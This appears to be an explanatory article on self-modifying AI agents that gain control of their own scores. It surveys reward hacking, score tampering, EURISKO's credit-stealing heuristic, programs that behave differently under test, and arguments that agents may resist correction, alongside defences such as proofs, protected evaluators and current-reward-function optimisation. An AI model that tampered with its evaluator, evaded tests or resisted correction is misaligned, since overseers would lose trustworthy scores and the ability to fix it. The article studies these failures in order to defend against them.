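# Self-modifying AI systems and the risk of optimising against metrics the system controls

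## How a system that changes itself can come to control its own score

A self-modifying AI system is a program that changes parts of itself to do its work better. Most current examples combine a large language model with a harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent that can do tasks such as fixing a bug in a software project. In the self-improvement loop, the system proposes a change to itself, tests the changed version on some tasks, keeps it if it scores well, and starts again from there.

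*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a system that improves itself to I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work on systems that generate and evaluate modified versions of themselves. Traditionally, such systems had to search enormous spaces of assembly-like code or raw network weights. A language model can write its edits in ordinary code and plain English, which makes the search small enough to be practical.

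Every such loop uses a number to decide which versions to keep. The designers may want a better programmer, but the loop measures only the share of tests that a version passes. That number is a proxy score, a stand-in for what the designers care about. The two usually rise together, but the score can rise alone if the system has some way of changing it other than doing better work. The search may then keep versions that alter the score and are no better at the task.

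### What can change

Ren and colleagues divide self-improving agents into those that update the model's weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) and those that update the harness (what surrounds the model). Weight updates are slow but can improve performance across many tasks. Harness updates are usually faster and easier to undo.

How much control a system can gain over its score depends on which parts of itself it can change. A change to a prompt alters only the instructions that the model reads. Harness code can open files and start other programs, so a change to it can affect anything the running program has permission to access. New weights can change the agent's behaviour in every situation at once, and no one can review them line by line like a code change. Some systems can also rewrite the search procedure, the code that decides which version to modify next and how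 many variants to try. The last part a system might change is the evaluator, which turns the agent's behaviour into a score and can be a test suite, a reward function, or a second model acting as judge.

Designers often declare the evaluator off limits, but this protects it only if the computer enforces the restriction. If the scoring script is in a folder where the agent can write, the agent can edit it, even if nobody intends it to.

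### The loop in five steps

The cycle runs: propose, run, evaluate, select, pass on. Control over each step gives a different kind of influence over the result.

The system first proposes an edit. If it can alter this step, it can change the instructions it follows when writing edits, the past results it consults, or the number of candidates it produces. These changes affect which parts of the system get edited, though they don't falsify a score directly. For example, a proposer that reads the scoring code for ideas is more likely to propose edits to it.

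Next, the changed version runs on the tasks, preferably inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. A version that controls its own run might allow itself more time or more attempts than its parent had, or load stored answers. The test can then be unfair even if the evaluator works correctly.

Evaluation turns the outputs into a score. An edit to this step might loosen the comparison between an answer and the correct one, or drop the hardest tasks from the average. The program must also record the score, and *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) treats recording as a separate point of failure. In its opening example, most of the edits in one large harness change are harmless, but two lines overwrite the overall accuracy with a fixed 1.0 just before the program saves it to disk, so the saved score is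 wrong even though the evaluator worked correctly.

In the selection step that follows, some loops keep only the top-scoring version, while others keep an archive of earlier versions and pick parents from it. An edit to this step could lower the acceptance threshold or remove competitors from the archive without changing any scores.

The last step passes the chosen version, its memory and the record of past results to the next round. If a parent version contains a line of code that writes 1.0 as its score, its descendants inherit that line, and each reports a perfect result without any new interference.

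Wang and colleagues define tampering by comparing the system before and after a change and checking whether some condition now fails, such as the requirement that a stored score match the computed one. The definition does not refer to the model's intent. It also does not require the change to have helped the version that made it, so it covers somewhat more than cheating for a higher score.

### Three ways for a good score to mean nothing

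The phrase "gaming the metric" covers at least three different failures that can raise a system's score without improving its work, and they need different fixes.

GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. It mutates the code, counts how many tests each mutant passes, and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg arrived at a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The search had found a flaw in the tests without changing them.

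A second experiment looks similar, but in it the search altered the test itself. The score rewarded programs whose output closely matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken got perfect scores at once. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring function gave full marks to that program and all its peers.

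Both cases are reward hacking, because the proxy score goes up without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Only the deletion is tampering, which is reward hacking that changes how results are produced, measured, recorded or selected. Careful test-writing can prevent the empty list but does little to prevent the deletion, since a better test kept in the same folder is just as easy to delete.

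The third failure is overfitting by chance, which requires no exploit. Suppose a loop produces 100 versions of an agent, none better than the original, and each has an even chance of solving any given task. The loop tests each version on 20 tasks. A typical version solves 10, but the probability that at least one solves 15 or more by luck is about 88%. If one does, the loop keeps it, and the measured success rate rises from 50% to at least 75% even though the agent is no better. The usual check is to test the chosen version on held-out tasks, which the system never saw during the search. Its success rate there will fall back to about 50%.

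Held-out tasks are a much weaker check on the other two failures. The program that returns an empty list will pass new sorting tests if they have the same flaw as the old ones. A version that writes 1.0 into the results file will do the same for the new tasks, unless they are scored by a separate evaluator that the system has not altered.

All three are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law, which correspond fairly well to the failures above.

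In the simplest mechanism the measure M equals the true goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Choosing the cases with the highest measure M selects partly for the goal G and partly for lucky noise, so the true quality of the chosen cases is predictably lower than their scores. The agent that got lucky on 20 tasks is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. A second mechanism appears when selection favours cases where the earlier relationship between M and G no longer holds. For example, the sorting test worked for programs of the sort a human would write but failed on one that no human would submit. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe metric manipulation, in which someone sets M directly without changing G, as when a teacher changes the grades.

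How much harm this does depends on how large the errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes two regimes. In weak Goodhart, the link between proxy and goal fades towards zero under strong selection, so further optimisation is useless. In strong Goodhart, the link turns negative and further optimisation makes things worse. Which regime applies depends on the tail of the gap between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Ordinary test noise has a thin tail, because luck on 20 tasks can raise an agent's score only so much. But an edit that writes in a perfect score creates the widest gap the scale allows, and does so as easily for a bad agent as for a good one.

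### Why selection makes rare tampering common

Tampering can be a common problem even if tampering edits are rare, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that 1 proposed edit in 50 happens to set the recorded score to the maximum, that honest edits never reach the maximum, and that proposals are independent of one another. The chance that a single proposal is clean is 0.98. The chance that all of 100 proposals are clean is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.13. So the probability that at least one of them tampers is

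1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

A rule that keeps the highest-scoring edit will choose one that tampers with the score whenever one is proposed. An inspector would find tampering in 2% of proposals picked at random, but in 87% of the proposals that win such searches.

The risk grows with the number of proposals searched. It is 18% with 10 proposals, just over half with 35, and 98% with 200. Making the tampering edit rarer lowers the risk, but a longer search raises it again. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 10% for 100 proposals and 95% for 3,000. Imperfect inspection has the same limit. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten tampering edits lowers the risk for 100 proposals from 87% to 18%, but it climbs back to 86% for 1,000 proposals.

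The result depends on the assumptions. If versions that don't tamper can also reach the maximum score, the tampering edit is selected only if the tie is broken in its favour. If tampering adds only a few points, a real improvement may outscore it. Proposals from one language model are also unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure for any given system could be well above or below the calculated one. The calculation also understates the harm, because once a version with a false perfect score becomes the parent, its children report perfect scores too, and the loop can no longer use the score to separate good versions from bad. This happened in a single step when the GenProg mutant deleted the target files.

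A system doesn't need to want a high score, or know that it has one, to come to control its score. GenProg's mutations were blind, and blind selection can even produce behaviour that looks like deliberate deception. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria bred self-copying programs and tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria had been feeding the same inputs to every program under test, and the survivors were programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs. After he changed the inputs to match normal conditions, the programs that survived only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their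 copying, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. In the end he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed the faster copiers as they ran.

The organisers picked these anecdotes from 90 submissions for their interest, so the anecdotes do not show how often such things occur. They do show that a search can reach these results without any intent. They also give some grounds for optimism, because in the GenProg cases the researchers eventually got working programs by patching the scoring or banning the behaviour. The researchers could do this because they investigated, and because the program under repair could not influence the fixes.

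Unlike random mutation, a language model that writes edits can read a test and work out how to pass it. This may make tampering edits more frequent or, with suitable training, less frequent. Their frequency in real systems has to be measured, but the calculation holds for any rate above zero if the search is long enough.

### EURISKO

The best-known early case of a self-modifying program that gained control of its own score occurred about four decades ago in EURISKO, which Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. EURISKO explored fields such as number theory, chip design and war games using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could apply those heuristics to one another to invent new ones. Each heuristic was a data record with labelled slots. One slot held its Worth, a number up to 1,000 that reflected how useful the heuristic had been. Another named the record's creator,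 either the person who had typed it in or the heuristic that had produced it.

Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, reports that one of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues could not see why it was so valuable until they monitored it closely. They found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, differs only in detail. In it, the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their creator slots.

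In terms of the loop, H59 tampered with the records. It changed the entry recording who had discovered what, and therefore who got the credit, without changing the discoveries or the rule that rewarded discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify all of EURISKO, including any safeguard he built. The same problem applies to any system with access to its own code. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not change.

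He mentions a second accident, this time in the selection step. During an experiment, the program produced a heuristic to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. That heuristic was one of the first the program eliminated, which ended the problem.

EURISKO was also very good at finding flaws in fixed rules. Lenat used it to design fleets for a national tournament of the space war game Traveller, and it won in 1981 and 1982. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that these were loopholes with little bearing on real naval design. He did not count them as failures, because the aim was to win the tournament. Whether an exploit is a fault therefore depends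 on what the score was for. H59 is a clearer failure, because nobody wanted a heuristic that only collected credit.

Lenat went through EURISKO's results roughly every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked, and he credited the 1981 win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism Schmidhuber made in 1987, conclude that the program's success depended heavily on its user as an outside evaluator. On that reading, Lenat was an independent check on EURISKO throughout, and he caught H59.

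The story rests on a paragraph in Lenat's paper and on Johnson's retelling. For forty years hardly anyone could check these accounts against the source code, because Lenat kept it private. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that a programmer came across the code in an archive of old Stanford files in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since run it with almost no changes.

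### Six responses

Lenat's protected code was one answer to the problem, and researchers have since developed at least six more. The strictest is to accept a change only with a mathematical proof that it helps, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003. A second is to design agents that have nothing to gain from interfering with their own reward. A third, used in systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, is to search widely, keep many versions in an archive, and score them all against a fixed test outside the agent. A fourth is to let the evaluator improve along with the agent, because any fixed test is expected to stop being useful eventually. A fifth is to use a promotion gate, a rule outside the agent's control that admits a proposed change only on sufficient statistical evidence. The sixth is to have people approve each new generation before the next one begins.

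## Accept a change only when it is proved to help

A long search for changes that pass a test suite tends to find some that pass for the wrong reason. Requiring proof avoids this if the axioms are true and the proof checker works, because a search through a million candidate proofs is then no more likely to end in a false theorem than a search through ten. A proof can also cover every input a program might receive, including those that arrive after it has changed itself again, whereas a test covers only the cases that somebody ran.

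The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the design mathematically and leaves open how to build a practical version.

### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. The machine may later rewrite both.

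The proof searcher works from axioms that the designers write in advance. Some describe the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory. Others give the machine's own initial code in full, which is possible because a program can contain instructions for printing itself. Environment axioms set out what the designers know about how the world responds to the machine, for example that its inputs follow an unknown probability distribution from a known set. Reward axioms assign values to particular inputs and costs to computation. Finally, the utility axioms define u, the quantity to maximise. Schmidhuber's main example is the expected sum of all rewards r from the present until the machine's life ends at time T:

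u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs, and the programs it rates as more probable at the outset get more time. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or a valid inference, so every line is a theorem. Each program can also put forward a replacement for the machine's current code. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has this form:

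u(switch to the replacement at time t) > u(keep the current code at time t)

If there is still time to act before t, the machine hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher. The proof only has to establish which utility is larger, without calculating either one.

Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better replacement the search might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal in this sense, but the new code need not be the best possible, and the result is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial search procedure. The utility of the first rewrite includes the effects of later ones, so they need no separate treatment.

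The result also requires the axioms to be consistent. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so a searcher with inconsistent axioms could prove any rewrite useful. A false axiom about the hardware could also let it prove that a bad rewrite is useful. Requiring a proof prevents a rewrite from being accepted because it passed a test by luck, but a long search can still find a proof that relies on a mistake in the axioms. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid part of this problem, since an event they give a 1% chance can happen without contradicting them.

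### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

Suppose a machine that acts only on proofs is considering a smarter successor that will do the same. The machine cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The machine has to reason about the successor abstractly instead, which the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls "Vingean reflection".

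The natural argument is that the successor will act only when it has proved the action good, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. The second step causes the trouble. Let S be the logical system that both machines use, and let Prov(φ) mean that S contains a proof of the statement φ. The first machine needs to prove

Prov(φ) → φ

for statements it has not yet proved. By Löb's theorem of 1955, if S proves this implication for some φ, then S already proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the consequence that a proof system can trust itself only where it already knows the answer.

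The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then φ". Assume that S proves Prov(φ) → φ. If S proves ψ, then it also proves that ψ is provable, and φ follows from the two together. This argument can be formalised in S, so S proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ). Combined with the assumption, this gives Prov(ψ) → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ. S therefore also proves Prov(ψ), and hence φ.

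A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. If the first machine uses S plus an axiom that S is sound, it can trust a successor that uses S alone. But that successor can't trust another machine that uses S, so each generation would have to reason with a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for "tiling" agents, whose properties repeat from one generation to the next.

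Löb's theorem limits which rewrites the machine can prove useful, but it doesn't refute Schmidhuber's optimality result, which covers only the rewrites that the machine does prove useful. One of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy case is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they permit are good, and proving that in general seems to need the step that Löb's theorem blocks. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) identifies the same difficulty: a self-modifying machine cannot affirm even that its reasoning before the change was sound.

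There are several partial solutions, each with a drawback. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. This let them build a model of the logic inside the logic itself and show that whatever the logic proves is true in that model.

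Another option is to restrict the successor. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, the problem becomes manageable if the successor may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Lenat protected some of EURISKO's code in this way, though for practical reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem can no longer be derived. The weakened logic requires little more than that an agent's beliefs don't contradict one another.

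*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It sketches proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers would not prefer to modify themselves. The assumptions are strong. In the most developed version, each self-modification can change the response to only one observation, and the agent must estimate the value of a future choice as well as if it already knew the choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorems give conditions under which an agent would leave itself unchanged, but they do not show that it can safely improve itself.

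MIRI treats the obstacle as an open problem in its research agenda. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares think real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs. They study such agents because proof seemed to them the best formal model available of how to reason about a smarter successor.

### A proof can favour tampering

Even if the self-trust problem were solved, a more basic one would remain. The Gödel machine proves only that a change raises u, the utility function its designers wrote down, and that function may not capture what they want.

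In Schmidhuber's formula, the reward at each step is a value in the machine's own memory. One of his sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits of memory are both 1. He assumes that only external inputs can change those bits, but a designer could get this wrong and leave the software able to write to them too.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and its ordinary work earns a reward of 3 on one step in ten, so its expected total is 300. A replacement program might spend 20 steps on preparation and then hold both bits at 1 for the remaining 980, which earns 2,940. Delaying the switch only loses reward, so the inequality in the target theorem is true and the machine may accept the replacement as soon as it finds a proof.

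The proof might also be fairly short. The reward from overwriting the bits follows from the hardware axioms, so the proof needs only one fact about the environment, which is that ordinary work will bring less reward. A proof that a new strategy does the real job better would need much more detail about the world. The search could therefore find the tampering rewrite first.

Schmidhuber comes close to this conclusion but does not draw it. He points out that in some environments the best policy is to repeat a single "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and that the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He also notes that the machine could not give itself a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards, because it would judge that rewrite by its present utility function. Some designs for agents with no motive to tamper use the same safeguard.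 But overwriting the reward bits changes only the numbers that go into the utility function, not the function itself.

The GenProg mutant that deleted its target files would pass the same kind of check. If u is the number the scoring function returns, deleting the files provably raises u. Making the reward bits read-only isn't enough, because a robot that can't write to them may still be able to interfere with the sensor that supplies them. MIRI's research agenda raises the concern that very capable agents that maximise a reward defined on their observations are likely to seize control of the observation channel.

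The alternative is to define utility over the state of the world. MIRI illustrates the difficulty with the simple goal of maximising the amount of diamond in the environment. The designers can specify diamond by its atomic structure, but the machine still has to work out which parts of its world model represent atoms, and that model may change as it learns physics. Designers don't even have such a specification for a goal like "useful software".

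### When self-modification preserves the ability to learn

A change that provably helps now can also make learning harder later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses an agent that accepts a change when it can prove an immediate rise in its utility on the finite evidence it has. The Gödel machine's utility, by contrast, covers the rest of its lifetime.

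Their main theorem uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of predictors is. It is the largest number of data points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, it is 3 for straight lines that separate points in a plane. A family is "distribution-free PAC learnable" if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to get that close to the best predictor in the family, whatever distribution the data come from.

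The theorem assumes that all data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the training and validation samples are independent, and that each prediction counts as simply right or wrong. The agent changes its family of predictors while everything else about it stays fixed. Under these assumptions and a standard technical condition, the family it effectively learns over is distribution-free PAC learnable if and only if there is a finite number K such that

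VC(G) ≤ K

where G is the union of all the families that the agent can reach under its own rule for accepting changes.

A limit on each family separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but the union of many such families can contain every possible predictor. A similar problem arises when an agent classifies points with polynomials and keeps raising the degree. Each new family has a finite VC dimension and fits the existing data at least as well as the last, but their union has an infinite VC dimension. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent whose utility includes a bonus for flexibility can keep taking such steps, each with a valid proof of immediate benefit, until the guarantee no longer holds.

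One proposal is to accept a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must reduce the error on validation data by a set margin beyond what chance could explain, and the new family of models must stay inside a larger family of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed before seeing the validation data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ, which limits how many changes the agent can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most 10 changes.

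An agent that crosses the boundary loses a worst-case guarantee but may still learn well. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn far better than such bounds predict. The theorem also assumes that the data and error measurements are genuine, so it doesn't protect against tampering. The two gates work only if the agent can't weaken them. Any rule for changing the gates would need its own safeguard, and the paper leaves this regress unsolved.

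### Was finding the proof ever the obstacle?

The usual objection to the Gödel machine is that almost no useful change can be proved beneficial. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, whether because no proof exists or because it runs out of time. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the machine only has to prove things about particular programs over a limited lifetime, and that humans face the same limits.

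When he revised the paper in 2006, one could also reasonably object that computers couldn't find difficult proofs without human help. That objection is much weaker now. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

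But Fermat's Last Theorem is a statement about whole numbers whose terms are all defined by the axioms of mathematics. No comparable statement exists for "this prompt makes the agent better at fixing the bugs that users care about". Someone would have to formalise which bugs users will report, how users will respond to a fix, and what makes a fix good. Schmidhuber regards all such assumptions as formalisable, and his environment axioms allow for uncertainty about them. But if the axioms allow a very wide range of possible worlds, few changes will provably help on average across them. Narrowing the range makes proofs easier to find, but those proofs may not apply to the real world.

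A better prover does not remove this trade-off or avoid the limits set by Löb's theorem. It would help with statements that are already precise but very hard to prove, such as claims about what a network with billions of known weights will do. For the changes that matter most in current agents, the lack of a formal model seems to be a larger obstacle than weak provers, and it probably was in 2003 as well.

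A proof is only as useful as the specification it is based on. GenProg produced a sorting program that always returned an empty list. This program provably satisfies the specification "the output is in order", but it fails if the specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

Designers can also require proof of something narrower than benefit, for instance that an edit can't write to the scoring code or the results file. This concerns only code and access permissions, which are much easier to formalise than users' needs. Such a requirement would have stopped the GenProg mutant from deleting its target files, provided it covered them. It doesn't show whether an edit improves the agent. For that, later systems use evidence instead of Schmidhuber's proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark results, and the Statistical Gödel Machine uses a statistical test.

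## Build an agent that has no reason to tamper

A Gödel machine can prove that overwriting its own reward bits is worthwhile, because its utility function counts those bits. One response is to change what the agent maximises, so that tampering gains it nothing. This protection would not depend on catching the agent tampering, and it would not weaken as the agent grew more capable. Most work on this idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses numerical rewards to learn which actions to take. Much of it concerns idealised agents that plan perfectly.

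### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave such an ideal agent a device they called a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also chooses a program d for the box to run:

observation = d(what the environment sent)

At first the program d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that shows anything at all. The box stands for any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

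Ring and Orseau compare four agents, all based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The first is a reinforcement learner. Its reward is part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. It has to be fairly sure that the box exists, because it could lose real reward by trying to use a box that isn't there. If ordinary behaviour gives an average reward of r, the agent will use the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, that is two thirds.

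A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and it prefers to get there sooner, so it programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility by guessing its next observation, so it makes the box produce something easy to guess. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it gets utility by ruling out possible environments, and observations it wrote itself rule out very little.

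Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments are not complete proofs. It also objects that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility function, whereas designers need a remedy that works for many kinds of agent. Someone who wants software bugs fixed can't use an agent whose only goal is to learn.

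Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner that already gets the maximum reward from the box can lose it only if something changes its code. They argue that in a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a program that sets the box to show zero, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent that only aims to survive. An agent that has tampered successfully may therefore resist repair.

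### Which utility function judges the future

The delusion box changes what an agent observes, but a self-modifying agent might also change how it judges those observations. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that chooses, with every action, both a move in the world and its next utility function or policy (the rule it uses to pick actions). In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

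Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future. Let u_t be its utility function at time t, h_k everything that has happened up to step k, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The three possibilities are:

hedonistic: V = E_same[ Σ γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k) ]

ignorant: V = E_same[ Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]

realistic: V = E_changed[ Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]

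Each sum starts at the current step t. E_same is the expected value if the agent's current policy keeps choosing its actions, and E_changed is the expected value if the modified agent chooses them.

Suppose that the chess agent earns an average utility of 0.6 per step and that γ is 0.9. Leaving itself alone is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 to all three agents. Suppose also that after typing the command it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard, starting with its next move. The agents value the command very differently:

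| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Its present one | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have after the change | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. A hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it might accidentally do so and ruin its performance. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies whose actions are also optimal by its original utility function. It may still modify itself, for instance to run faster.

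The last theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on which modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent reaches.

Even then, it applies only to changes in the utility function, not to changes in its inputs. The realistic chess agent won't type the command, but it may still rewrite the chessboard program to report wins, which amounts to using a delusion box.

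The realistic agent protects its original utility function even when that function is wrong. It therefore has a reason to resist correction if its designers made a mistake, and to stop itself from learning if they meant it to learn its goals gradually. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an agent correctly given the goal of human welfare has a reason to resist correction, because it can weaken the few people able to override it without making humanity as a whole much worse off. This applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled. An agent that is truly uncertain about its goal has a reason to accept correction, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and its overseers are rational.

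### Finding tampering incentives in a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to look for incentives. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises, and circles are everything else that matters. Arrows into circles and diamonds show what can affect what, while arrows into squares show what the agent knows when it decides.

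An agent has an incentive to influence something only if it can do so and this would raise its reward. That thing must therefore lie on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. If there is no such chain, the diagram rules out a tampering incentive, however capable the agent is. A chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. The program calculates the reward as

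reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

where D and K are each +1 or −1. By mistake, the program starts with the values that reward rocks, D = −1 and K = +1. A user stands on one square, and if the agent steps there the values change to the correct ones, D = +1 and K = −1. Two other squares hold D and K themselves, and stepping on either flips its sign.

A standard reinforcement learner maximises the reward it will receive, whatever D and K are at the time. In the diagram, a chain runs from its action through D and K to the reward. Its best plan is to set both values to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds. One diamond and one rock in the goal area then earn a total of 2 at every step, instead of the 0 they would earn under the correct values.

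The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose, for the Gödel machine. The agent predicts future states and scores them all with the reward function it has now. Let S_t be the state of the grid at time t and Θ_t the values of D and K at that time. An agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) rather than the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). Flipping D or K no longer raises the total directly, because the agent still scores future states with the values from time k.

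Flipping the values would still change what the agent does later, and the agent can be designed to treat that change in two ways. An agent that takes it into account foresees that after meeting the user it would start pushing rocks out of the goal area, which is bad by its present standard. It therefore walks around the user, keeps its faulty reward function and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if it would pursue its present goal forever has no reason to avoid the user or to flip the values. It gets corrected when it crosses the user's square and then collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

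The second agent makes the same assumption as the ignorant agent of the 2016 paper. Indifference to changes in itself was a fault in the ignorant agent, which could damage itself by accident, but it lets the user correct the second agent. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting people change it.

The result for the correctable agent needs two assumptions. Rewards must depend only on the state of the world, and the reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Privacy is doubtful in a self-improvement loop, where the search procedure uses each version's score to select which version runs next.

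The method also needs an addition to handle false inputs. In a second grid, the agent can in effect stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. This leaves its reward function unchanged, so scoring the future with the present function doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues turn to computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has stuck a picture on its camera can still know where the real diamonds are. But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may gain by entering states that the function misinterprets. This is difficult when the agent is a neural network, because nobody designed its internal states.

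Everitt and colleagues limit their claims to the training objective. A network trained on a safe objective could still pursue something else, and the objective could be a poor description of what people want.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea on neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agents learn from the approval of a supervisor, who rates how good each action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent can then choose the action with the highest rating and doesn't need to plan ahead.

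Normally the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the rating can raise its own score. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and training changes the probability of the rated action.

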